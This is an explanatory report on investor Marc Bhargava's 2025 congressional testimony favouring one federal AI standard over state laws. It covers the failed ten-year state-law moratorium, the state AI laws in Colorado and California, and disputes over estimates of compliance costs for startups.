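# Marc Bhargava's case for one federal AI standard in place of differing state laws

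## Who is Marc Bhargava, and what was Congress deciding when he testified?

Marc Bhargava is a managing director at General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies and profits if they grow. On 21 May 2025 he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on how the country should regulate artificial intelligence. He argued for a national framework in place of a "patchwork", the critics' word for state AI laws that differ in definitions, duties and enforcement. Congress was considering a blunter measure that week, a provision in the Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. Its drafters titled it "Moratorium", and it became known by that name. The House passed the bill with the provision included the day after Bhargava testified, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision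 on 1 July.

### A founder turned investor

Before he became an investor at General Catalyst, Bhargava worked at Airbnb, McKinsey and Castanea Partners, then co-founded and ran Tagomi, a brokerage that helped institutions invest in digital assets, according to *Marc Bhargava*, his biography on General Catalyst's website. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase bought Tagomi in 2020, and Tagomi is now Coinbase Prime. At General Catalyst he works on what the firm calls its creation strategy, which includes founding companies in-house and buying existing service and software businesses to rework them with AI. So the firm has money in both developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them to serve or judge people.

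In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava*, Bhargava (2025) offered his views "on behalf of GC", his firm General Catalyst, and said it had backed more than 800 startups, including Airbnb, Stripe and the defence company Anduril. Under questioning, he named two leading AI laboratories as investments, Anthropic in the United States and Mistral in France. He also holds personal stakes outside the firm in AI startups such as Harvey AI and Together AI. General Catalyst, and in some cases Bhargava himself, would gain financially if compliance became cheaper for these companies. This is a reason to check his claims about cost against other evidence, but not to dismiss them, since an investor in hundreds of startups also has a good view of what they spend.

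### Floors and ceilings

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state one, and Congress can choose how much state law to displace. A federal floor sets a national minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling bars them from going further. Suppose Congress required every chatbot to announce once that it is a machine. A state could still require an hourly reminder if that rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Under a ceiling, a company that made the single announcement would have met its duty in all fifty states. Someone who objects to differing state laws therefore needs a ceiling, at least on the points where states differ, because a floor lets each state add its own requirements.

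Congress usually preempts state law by subject. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a critic of the moratorium who favours narrower preemption, describes precedents in *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025). The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left alone state rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots. Federal law on medical devices preempts far more, but it replaces the state rules with an elaborate federal regime. The moratorium was as broad as the medical device law and came with even less federal regulation than the airline act. It was neither a floor nor a ceiling, because it contained no federal standard for AI companies to meet.

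### The House text

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the first version on Sunday 11 May 2025. Section 43201 of the committee's *Committee Print* (2025) gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. The next subsection barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The committee advanced the package early on 14 May, a week before the hearing, after an amendment to remove the moratorium failed (Hendrix, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, 2025).

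Republicans then changed the wording before the floor vote. The later text, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), covered state and local laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" these systems once they had "entered into interstate commerce". It also let states keep enforcing any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson linked the changes to the need to keep prosecuting cases involving child sexual abuse material, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from IAPP, the privacy profession's association. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

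The definitions were broad. An "automated decision system" meant any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That would seem to include an ordinary statistical credit score, which lenders used long before chatbots.

It is less clear which laws the text spared. Its defenders pointed to the exception for generally applicable laws, such as fraud statutes, that cover AI without singling it out. A state could impose a requirement on AI under such a law if it treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. But the drafters joined the exception's conditions with "and", so a literal reading also required a law to have the "primary purpose and effect" of removing obstacles to AI or streamlining procedures for its adoption. No fraud statute has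 that purpose. A fraud statute might still survive because it does not regulate AI models in the first place, which seems to be what the sponsors meant. A court could have gone either way, and Bullock notes that people disputed the exact scope of the House version.

### The hearing of 21 May

The subcommittee met for a little over two hours, between the committee's vote and the floor vote, with Gus Bilirakis of Florida in the chair. The official transcript is the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, mostly criticized the European Union's AI Act and backed the moratorium when asked. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued for the moratorium as "breathing space" for innovators. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the large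 technology companies, opposed it and wanted existing state measures treated as "the floor, not the ceiling". Bhargava was the fourth witness and the only one from an investment firm. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's bipartisan AI task force, described Bhargava's position as "supportive but with some caveats".

The two parties were closer on the patchwork of state laws than the vote counts suggest. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and a fierce opponent of the moratorium, agreed that varying state laws are bad for innovation, business and consumers. She and her colleagues objected that Republicans wanted to block state laws before writing the federal one. Kim Schrier of Washington asked for national protections first, then preemption. Obernolte, drawing on his experience with privacy law, argued that states that had already legislated felt "a creative ownership"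 over their rules and had become the main opponents of a single federal privacy standard. He wanted Congress to act before the same thing happened with AI. Democrats blamed the lack of a federal privacy standard on House Republican leaders, who they said had killed a bipartisan bill the year before under pressure from large technology companies.

The letters that members entered into the record disagreed in the same way. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), more than thirty founders of small AI companies supported the moratorium as a "reset" and hoped Congress would quickly follow it with clear standards. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, instead asked for national baseline safeguards that left states room to do more.

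### What the Senate changed

The moratorium was in a budget bill because such bills can pass the Senate by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, whereas an ordinary bill needs sixty votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. At the hearing, Obernolte justified the moratorium's place in the bill by saying it made no sense to spend $500 million on AI for the government while state laws interfered with the effort. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, instead made the ban a condition on federal money, so that a state would have to hold off on AI regulation to remain eligible for extra broadband grants. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, an account by lawyers at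 the firm Covington.

There was also a dispute over how much money a state could lose. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the restriction applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, and Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* ties the first Senate text, of 5 June, to $500 million in new broadband money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, maintained that the revised language of late June tied the whole $42 billion broadband programme to the restriction. She repeated the figure after the vote in a press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The difference matters because many states could have given up a share of $500 million to keep their laws, but few could have given up their share of $42 billion.

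### Why it failed

State officials were the broadest group of opponents. Forty state attorneys general argued in a 16 May letter to congressional leaders that states had acted on the harms of AI while Congress had not. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, described the letter at the hearing. Its examples included state laws against AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes that mislead voters, algorithms that set rents, and spam calls. The moratorium would have suspended such protections without replacing them.

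Obernolte replied that critics should "read the freaking bill", since any consumer protection law that did not specifically target AI would stay in force. If his reading of that exception is right, fraud laws would still apply. But the exception would not cover most of the attorneys general's list, because laws on deepfakes or rent-setting algorithms do specifically target AI. A separate exception for criminal penalties, added after their letter, protected some of these laws but not the civil ones.

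Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which Bhargava had cited as a General Catalyst investment, opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* opinion essay of 5 June 2025. He called a ten-year ban too blunt for a technology that was changing so fast, and warned that without a federal plan the country would have neither state action nor a national policy to fall back on. He wanted Congress to write a transparency standard for the developers of the most powerful models, and he accepted that such a standard could then override state laws. Obernolte had already told the subcommittee at the hearing that "No one wants this to be 10 years". He said that he would have preferred months and that the long term was meant to push everyone to negotiate.

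Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta backed the measure and made it a top priority, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). But seventeen Republican governors opposed it. Some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked the risk to internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The most important Republican opponent was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice without consent, and she had argued since May that Congress should not suspend such laws until it had passed a federal law to preempt them.

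Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the term from ten years to five and exempt some state laws, including ones on child safety and the ELVIS Act. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes critics' objection that the deal could still block a state rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On Monday night Blackburn withdrew from the deal, citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the provision. Cruz answered that the agreement had protected children and artists, that President Trump had called it "terrific", and that "outside interests" had defeated it. He blamed China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, among others, but did not mention the Republican governors.

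The operative text of Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment was "Strike section 40012." The Senate agreed to the amendment after four in the morning on 1 July, in record vote 363, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), a copy of the congressional record. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

The 99 to 1 vote is a poor measure of the Senate's opinion of preemption. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, and he maintained that the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had stayed with it. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, thought hours before the vote that it might survive. Cantwell welcomed the result partly because it left Congress free to write a national AI framework. President Trump signed the budget bill on 4 July without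 the provision, and Guthrie, whose committee had drafted it, promised to keep working for preemption.

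## Why did Bhargava want one federal standard, and what would it contain?

In his written testimony, Bhargava said that "a national regulatory framework is preferable to a patchwork of state policies", but he gave few reasons there. He made most of his argument, which concerns startups, across his answers to members' questions.

### The argument from startups

Bhargava based his argument on competition with China. When Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, asked whether the United States still led in AI, Bhargava said it did, but only narrowly. He said many Chinese models were "85 to 90 percent of the way there", though he did not say which tests the percentage came from. He added that the United States had four or five leading laboratories and China had two. He credited the US lead to startups, "not to Big Tech". He said very few people had heard of OpenAI before it launched ChatGPT in November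 2022, and he put Anthropic in the same class. On this view, anything that handicaps startups also endangers the US lead.

Bhargava argued that differing state laws handicap startups because, unlike large companies, they don't have "buildings full of lawyers, buildings full of compliance folks." He had faced the same problem as a founder. He also doubted that states had the capacity to keep up with AI models that change every three to six months. He thought the states meant to protect consumers and were legislating partly because the federal government had not acted. He urged members of Congress to turn the 2024 report of the House's bipartisan AI task force into law.

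The weakest part of Bhargava's argument is its contrast between startups and Big Tech. Amba Kak told the subcommittee that newer AI companies depend on the largest technology firms, which own the computing resources and control the routes to customers. Bhargava's two examples, OpenAI and Anthropic, fit that description. OpenAI had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft, and Anthropic had taken billions from Amazon and Google. Both could also afford lawyers by 2025. His point about compliance applies more to younger companies that might become the next OpenAI, and it is hard to know how many of those a state law would stop.

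Bhargava named other sources of the American lead. He told Lori Trahan that research funding and immigration mattered a great deal, and that immigrants or their children had founded 46 percent of Fortune 500 companies. He told another member that universities and startups were the advantage China could not copy. If he was right, state AI laws could burden startups and still make little difference to the race with China.

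### Uniform rules and light rules

Bhargava wanted AI rules to be light and the same in every state. He usually asked for both at once, but they are separate requests, since Congress could pass a single AI law that was very strict.

The point about lawyers supports uniformity. A startup that has to comply with fifty statutes pays lawyers to read them all, even if each one requires little. The speed of change is more a reason for light, or at least general, rules. Bhargava told Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, that Congress should set guidelines and processes and not get "too into the weeds", since a detailed rule would soon describe obsolete models. His firm had taken the same position when it launched its policy institute. Washington AI Network's *General Catalyst CEO Hemant Taneja and General Catalyst Institute President Teresa Carlson* (2024) includes the remark that "light touch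 regulation is good, over-regulation stomps out innovation".

He also warned that "inflexible or premature regulation" could push innovation offshore. This too is a complaint about strictness, and it doesn't fit state laws well, because a company that moves from Denver to London still has to follow Colorado's AI law if it does business in Colorado.

The states' lack of expertise is a reason for federal rules only if the federal government has more, as it may in the development of large models. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study of how Congress handled earlier technologies, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, because it is a national industry and the federal government was building up unusual expertise in it. But they thought many uses of AI, such as assessing mortgage applications, suited state regulation.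 Bhargava did not distinguish between developing models and using them. The distinction would matter to his firm, because many of the companies he described to the subcommittee sell AI for a particular use, such as nursing or medical note-taking.

### Europe as a warning

Most of his evidence for light rules came from Europe, where General Catalyst also invests. He was more measured about Europe than some of the Republicans who questioned him. He said European governments were "coming from a good place" and agreed with Trahan that regulation was only one of many things holding Europe back, along with fragmented markets and 24 official languages.

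Bhargava gave two specific complaints. One was that some of the firm's European companies had faced audits of three models, sent in their materials, waited more than a year and "never really heard back". He named neither the companies nor the law involved, and most of the duties in the EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect. If the story is right, the problem was that the regulator had too few competent staff, which could also happen under an American federal law. Bhargava recognized this and said that a federal framework would need an agency with people who could discuss the disclosures with the companies making them.

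His other complaint was that the AI Act, in what he thought was Article 10, required datasets to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. He said he had probably never seen an error-free dataset. That was the wording of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which the EU softened before adopting the law in 2024. The final Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems, and it requires their data to be free of errors and complete to the best extent possible, given the system's intended purpose. This is not the impossible standard he suggested, though a startup might still find it vague and expensive to meet.

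Europe is a poor argument against a patchwork of state laws, because the AI Act is a single standard for the whole European market. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce cited it as one at the hearing, remarking that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. If the Act is as bad for startups as Bhargava believed, then one uniform law can hurt them badly, and the content of a federal standard matters at least as much as having only one.

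### What the standard would contain

The four recommendations at the end of his written testimony would not oblige a company to do anything:

- Investors should demand transparency, less bias and ethical standards from startups early on.
- Developers should adopt algorithmic audits, model cards (short standard documents on a model's purpose, construction and failings) and red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it behave badly), all as "industry best practice".
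- Industry, academia and civil society should write standards and test systems together with government.
- Government should fund research and run pilot programmes and sandboxes, which are supervised trials of a product under relaxed rules while regulators watch.

He became more specific under questioning. Gus Bilirakis, the chairman, asked how investors already dealt with the risks of AI, and Bhargava listed four checks that General Catalyst makes before it invests in any AI company. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, later asked about standard documentation for developers, and he proposed federal disclosure rules that covered the same four areas:

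1. *Data.* The company would disclose how it gathers the data it trains on. General Catalyst also asks how founders filter it.
2. *Training.* The company would report how it trains its models.
3. *Testing.* People would test a model's outputs, and so would other AI models from third parties, which he thought would save money.
4. *Possible harms.* The company, even if it was a startup, would write an account of the downstream effects of its technology. The firm's own version asks founders specifically for the negative ones.

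Lee then asked him whether the disclosures should be voluntary, compulsory only for certain high-risk applications, or compulsory across the industry. Bhargava said that government should require them "as long as it is minimalistic". This was his clearest commitment to binding regulation, and it went well beyond the "best practice" of his written testimony. But he did not choose between Lee's two compulsory versions. A rule for high-risk applications might cover a startup that screens job applicants but not one that drafts advertisements, while an industry-wide rule would cover both.

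Bhargava presented the burden as manageable because General Catalyst, with about 200 people, already does all this for its investments. That comparison somewhat understates the burden. A founder answers an investor privately and before a deal, whereas a legal disclosure may become public and a false one may bring penalties. A company might also have to revise its disclosure whenever the model changes, which Bhargava said happens every few months. He did not say how often companies would report, who would read the reports or what the penalties would be.

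In his written testimony, Bhargava gave academia and civil society a part in writing the rules. In his answers he mostly stressed startups, and he told Kean that the guidelines should not come simply from "think tanks or politicians or others". Startups know what they can comply with, but they also have an obvious interest in what counts as minimalistic.

Bhargava wanted a framework that "protects fundamental rights", but the four disclosures would only produce information. Nothing he proposed would forbid a use of AI or let a rejected loan applicant appeal. Kak agreed with him about transparency but called it "the bare minimum". She also wanted bans on the worst practices and limits on the collection of personal data.

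Bhargava's proposed disclosure rules resemble some of the state rules he wanted to replace. Kak described Colorado's law as baseline disclosures plus impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. These assessments are fairly similar to the account of possible harms that Bhargava would require of a startup. But Kak's description omits the law's duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, which is a much heavier obligation than anything Bhargava suggested.

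Health care was his main example for sandboxes. When Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked for sandboxes that had worked, he instead described Hippocratic AI, a General Catalyst investment that makes software for nurses. He suggested that government, companies and investors could watch such products in use to learn how to regulate AI in medicine. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and a physician, later asked him whether the patchwork of state laws put patients' lives at risk. Bhargava replied that federal regulation would let the technology spread faster and "save more lives quickly", but he did not quite say that the patchwork endangered patients.

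### His position on the moratorium

Bhargava never mentioned the moratorium in his written testimony or in any of his answers. The only statement at the hearing that he backed it came from Jay Obernolte, who described him as "supportive but with some caveats" while summing up the positions of three of the witnesses. Obernolte asked only Heather about the moratorium. Bhargava then took questions from six more members and did not correct the description, but none of them asked for his view of the moratorium either.

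Other accounts are consistent with Bhargava's silence on the moratorium. In *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*, Hendrix (2025) picked a key quotation from each witness. He chose statements supporting a moratorium from Heather and from Adam Thierer, and the line about a national framework from Bhargava. General Catalyst's list of its policy institute's work on AI includes a letter on the White House's AI Action Plan and a response on AI regulatory reform, but no statement on the moratorium.

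His remarks lend support to both sides of the moratorium debate. He complained about state-by-state compliance, which was the main argument for the moratorium. But he also warned that "a complete absence of guardrails" could cause real harm to society and erode public trust, and the moratorium included no new guardrails. Its supporters would answer that fraud and civil rights laws already provide some. The task force report he wanted Congress to enact did not recommend a moratorium, according to Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. In a statement that Kim Schrier read out, Pallone said the report recommended a study of preemption and advised Congress to be precise about scope if it preempted state laws.

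So Bhargava wanted Congress to replace state rules with "one framework". He did not say whether it should suspend them before the framework existed.

### Which should come first?

The main dispute at the hearing was whether federal protections should come before preemption. Kathy Castor accused Republicans of "putting the cart before the horse", and Schrier also wanted protections first. Kak gave the fullest reasons. She said Congress's record on technology inspired no confidence that federal rules would follow, and that courts could not always repair the damage later. She cited Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. She added that many AI customers are small businesses, which also need protection from sellers who exaggerate what their products can do. Bhargava mostly described small companies as burdened by regulation.

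Obernolte supported the freeze because he had learned from privacy law that states defend the rules they already have, and he hoped a freeze would push everyone to negotiate. He denied that the freeze was a gift to Big Tech, arguing as Bhargava did that large companies can cope with a thousand state laws but "two innovators in a garage" cannot. Trahan expected the freeze to instead give Congress one more reason not to act.

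Fu and Phillips-Robins found that, historically, Congress has not usually preempted state law without a federal replacement. They argued that compromise is most likely when an industry fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule. This supports Trahan's position, since a moratorium would have removed that fear for ten years. But they also thought that the best time to preempt is before state rules become entrenched, which was Obernolte's worry. They added that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there.

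Congress can avoid the dispute by passing the standard and the preemption together, which seems closest to what Bhargava asked for. Obernolte and Trahan tried this in a June 2026 draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It combined duties for large developers with a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That month Anthropic, one of Bhargava's examples, asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026).

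### The 1996 precedent

Bhargava's historical model was the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In his written testimony, he said that when the World Wide Web was new, states passed a patchwork of laws on "privacy and fraud" because there was no federal framework, and that Congress allowed the internet to grow by creating one with the 1996 act. When he read the testimony aloud, he said only that the state laws addressed "various issues". He gave no example of such a law in either version.

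The act helped the internet through Section 230, which protects websites from liability for most of what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. But it did not create a national standard on privacy or fraud for the internet. By Obernolte's account at the hearing, Congress still had no federal privacy standard 29 years later, and states still enforced their own laws against fraud. The internet therefore grew without the uniform rules that Bhargava credited. But most of that growth came before states wrote broad privacy laws (California passed the first in 2018), so it is not good evidence that a patchwork of state laws is harmless.

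Thierer offered a different precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on the internet. The act is a reasonable model for a moratorium, but a less reasonable one for a national standard.

Food labelling is a better match for Bhargava's proposal. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that in the late 1980s many states began considering their own nutrition labels, and food manufacturers lobbied Congress to preempt them. The first Bush administration had doubts, and state leaders feared the federal rules would be weak. Congress won the administration over by writing tough national rules that states could enforce but not change, so the manufacturers got a single standard but not a minimalistic one.

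## Do differing state AI laws burden startups as he says?

Bhargava gave one example from his own experience, his digital-asset company Tagomi, when Thomas Kean asked him, as a former founder, what a patchwork of state laws does in practice. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, he said Tagomi operated across several states and found it very hard to compete with a larger rival because it had no lawyers or compliance teams to work through each state's rules. He did not name a state, a law or a cost. He added that the point applied to innovation in general, not only to AI.

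The comparison with AI is imperfect. Companies that hold or move digital currency for customers often need a licence from each state before they can serve anyone there, but neither Colorado nor California requires a startup to get a licence before selling AI software.

Bhargava named neither of those states in his written statement or his answers at the hearing. Others made the case about Colorado. Gabe Evans, a Republican who had voted against Colorado's AI law as a state legislator, read out complaints that it created a "complex compliance regime". He then revealed that they came from Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed the law and now supported the moratorium. Adam Thierer told Evans that Colorado officials had tried to review the law and still couldn't settle what "developer" or "consequential decision" meant.

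### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's AI law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), covered high-risk AI systems, which make "consequential decisions" about people or weigh heavily in them. These decisions concern education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company could establish a presumption that it had done so by completing certain tasks, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes:

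- A developer had to give its customers the documents they needed for an impact assessment, publish a summary of its high-risk systems, and report known risks of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days.
- A deployer had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. It also had to tell people when AI weighed in a decision about them, let them correct their data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

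Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A company also had a defence if it followed a recognized risk framework and took steps to find and fix its own violations.

The law's small-business exemption mostly helped companies that use AI, not those that build it. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website notices if they did not train the system on their own data, according to the National Law Review. For example, a 20-person startup that sold software for ranking job applicants was a developer and had to produce the documents, though it could use the exemption if it bought another company's software to hire its own staff.

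In the end, no company had to do any of this. The legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit went ahead (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, on 14 May.

SB 189 drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer must tell its customers the product's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, and its known limits and harmful uses. A deployer must notify people before it uses the technology in a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's part in it, and the person can ask for corrections and a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers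 and deployers must keep records for three years. The attorney general must give companies a chance to fix violations, within 60 days according to a BillTrack50 (2026) summary published before final passage.

The new law would still apply to the startup that ranks job applicants but not to one that drafts advertisements, because a developer must make these disclosures only if it marketed, sold or configured its product for consequential decisions.

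SB 189 requires developers to make disclosures similar to those Bhargava wanted from a federal law, but not the reports on training and testing that he also wanted. So by 2026 he had little reason to call Colorado's law too burdensome, though he could still object that it applied only in Colorado. He could also point to the waste, since any startup that had paid a lawyer to prepare for the 2024 law had to start again.

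### California

California's best-known AI bills barely affect small companies. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans, a means of shutting models down and outside audits, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. A startup that adapted one of those models would have had a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the adaptation. Newsom objected partly to the bill's focus on large models, because he thought smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous.

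SB 53, which he signed a year later, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only a few companies reach. They must publish reports on their models and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These rules cover Anthropic but not a typical startup. Most startups build on models made by other companies, according to *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*, a guide from Engine, which lobbies for startups.

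Engine worries that the large developers will pass their costs on. That seems unlikely to matter much under SB 53, since a safety plan costs very little compared with training a model the law covers. It could matter more if a state made developers liable for what their customers do.

The state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions are more likely to affect ordinary businesses. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them, must tell them beforehand and often let them opt out. But the rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, generally those with more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue or a large trade in personal data. Many startups fall below those thresholds, but some of their customers will be covered and will want the startups to supply the information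 they need to comply.

Since January 2026, a less famous California law has required generative AI developers of any size to publish a general description of their training data. This requirement, too, resembles one of the disclosures Bhargava proposes.

### Where the patchwork is growing

The best evidence for Bhargava's complaint comes from laws that states passed after he testified. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in their 2026 sessions, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). States moved away from broad laws like Colorado's and toward narrower ones on particular products. Nearly 100 of the bills dealt with chatbots, and at least a dozen of those became law.

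These chatbot laws differ a good deal. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond when users express thoughts of self-harm. Oregon lets individuals sue. Maine banned therapy chatbots. Tennessee, in Engine's hostile summary, made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, and allowed damages of $150,000. A small company offering one chatbot nationwide would have to study all of these laws, and adding a disclosure would not satisfy Maine's ban.

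Health care was another popular subject. Colorado restricted AI in mental health therapy and barred insurers from denying coverage solely because of AI-generated group data. Bhargava had told the subcommittee that his firm, General Catalyst, had invested in more than 100 health care companies, so these laws may affect it more than Colorado's broad law would have.

State laws on the largest models have become more similar. New York amended its law to align with California's SB 53, and Illinois adopted most of the same requirements but added outside audits from 2028. The companies that build the largest models, which can best afford lawyers, therefore face some of the most consistent rules.

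### What the cost figures measure

At the hearing, Evans asked Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce whether he had data on the financial effect of contradictory state laws. Heather mentioned an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one element of the EU's AI Act. He admitted that he didn't know of good data on what Colorado's law would cost companies, because it was not yet in force.

Six months later, the Chamber published a national estimate by Crenshaw and Richards (2025). It built on a Common Sense Institute study, which had projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the 2024 law. The Chamber modeled what would happen if the requirements of Colorado's law applied nationwide. In one version, small businesses' investment in AI slowed by 0.17 percent and the country lost 92,000 jobs. Another version applied the institute's projected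 1 percent reduction in productivity to the whole country and produced losses of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP.

The larger result depends almost entirely on that 1 percent, which is a projection about a law that never took effect. A more basic problem is that neither result measures the effect of differing state laws, because the model gives every state the same law. The Chamber's estimate of the damage would have been the same if Congress had adopted Colorado's 2024 law as the single federal standard.

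Crenshaw and Richards also reported that 65 percent of small businesses worried about the costs of conflicting state and local laws, and that a third would cut back their use of AI if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California. These are mostly businesses that use AI, not startups that sell it, and their owners were saying what they expected to do. Crenshaw and Richards put the cost of California's new rules at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in the state, which includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as rules on automated decisions.

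Another widely repeated figure is that a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs turns a startup's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt of the law firm Dentons attributed it to "Harvard Kennedy School researchers" in Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026). The figure comes from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) by Weiyue Wu and Shaoshan Liu, who were the chief operating officer and chief executive of PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle startup. The Harvard label probably comes from a version in the Kennedy School Review, a student journal, titled *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*.

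The figure comes from a hypothetical set of accounts:

| | Startup, before | Startup, after | "Tech giant", before | "Tech giant", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Gross profit (40%) | $800,000 | $800,000 | $8,000,000 | $8,000,000 |
| Fixed compliance cost | $200,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Variable compliance cost (5%) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
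| Other expenses (12%) | $240,000 | $240,000 | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Operating income | $260,000 | −$140,000 | $4,400,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Operating margin | 13% | −7% | 22% | 20% |

A 200 percent rise means that the fixed cost triples, so the company pays the original amount twice more. The margin therefore falls by twice the fixed cost's share of revenue:

fall in margin = 2 × ($200,000 ÷ $2,000,000) = 2 × 10% = 20 percentage points

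The startup's margin can fall 20 points only because fixed compliance costs already took 10 percent of its revenue. With variable costs included, it spent 15 percent of its revenue on compliance before anything changed. The larger company pays the same fixed amount, but that is 1 percent of its revenue, so its margin falls only two points. The example illustrates Bhargava's argument that fixed costs hurt small companies more, but it isn't evidence of how large those costs are, because Wu and Liu chose the numbers.

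The Chamber's California figure of $16,000 is 0.8 percent of the same startup's revenue. It would take about sixteen such costs to eliminate its $260,000 profit, if none of the work carried over from one state to another. For a younger company with revenue of $200,000, one such cost would be 8 percent of revenue.

Wu and Liu also reported real costs, but none of their three cases involved an American state law. PerceptIn spent $300,000 a year on testing in China, where it had to design its own tests because no rules existed. In a European city, it budgeted $10,000 for a regulatory process that cost $200,000 because each answer led to more questions. In Japan, it spent $500,000, partly on marketing, to win officials' confidence. Costs averaged $344,000 per project.

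Richardson and Tanenblatt combined the European budget of $10,000 with the $344,000 average and presented the result as the cost of dealing with American AI regulation. The cases are better evidence for clear rules than for uniform ones. Wu and Liu wanted a global standard and an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which is much more regulation than Bhargava had in mind.

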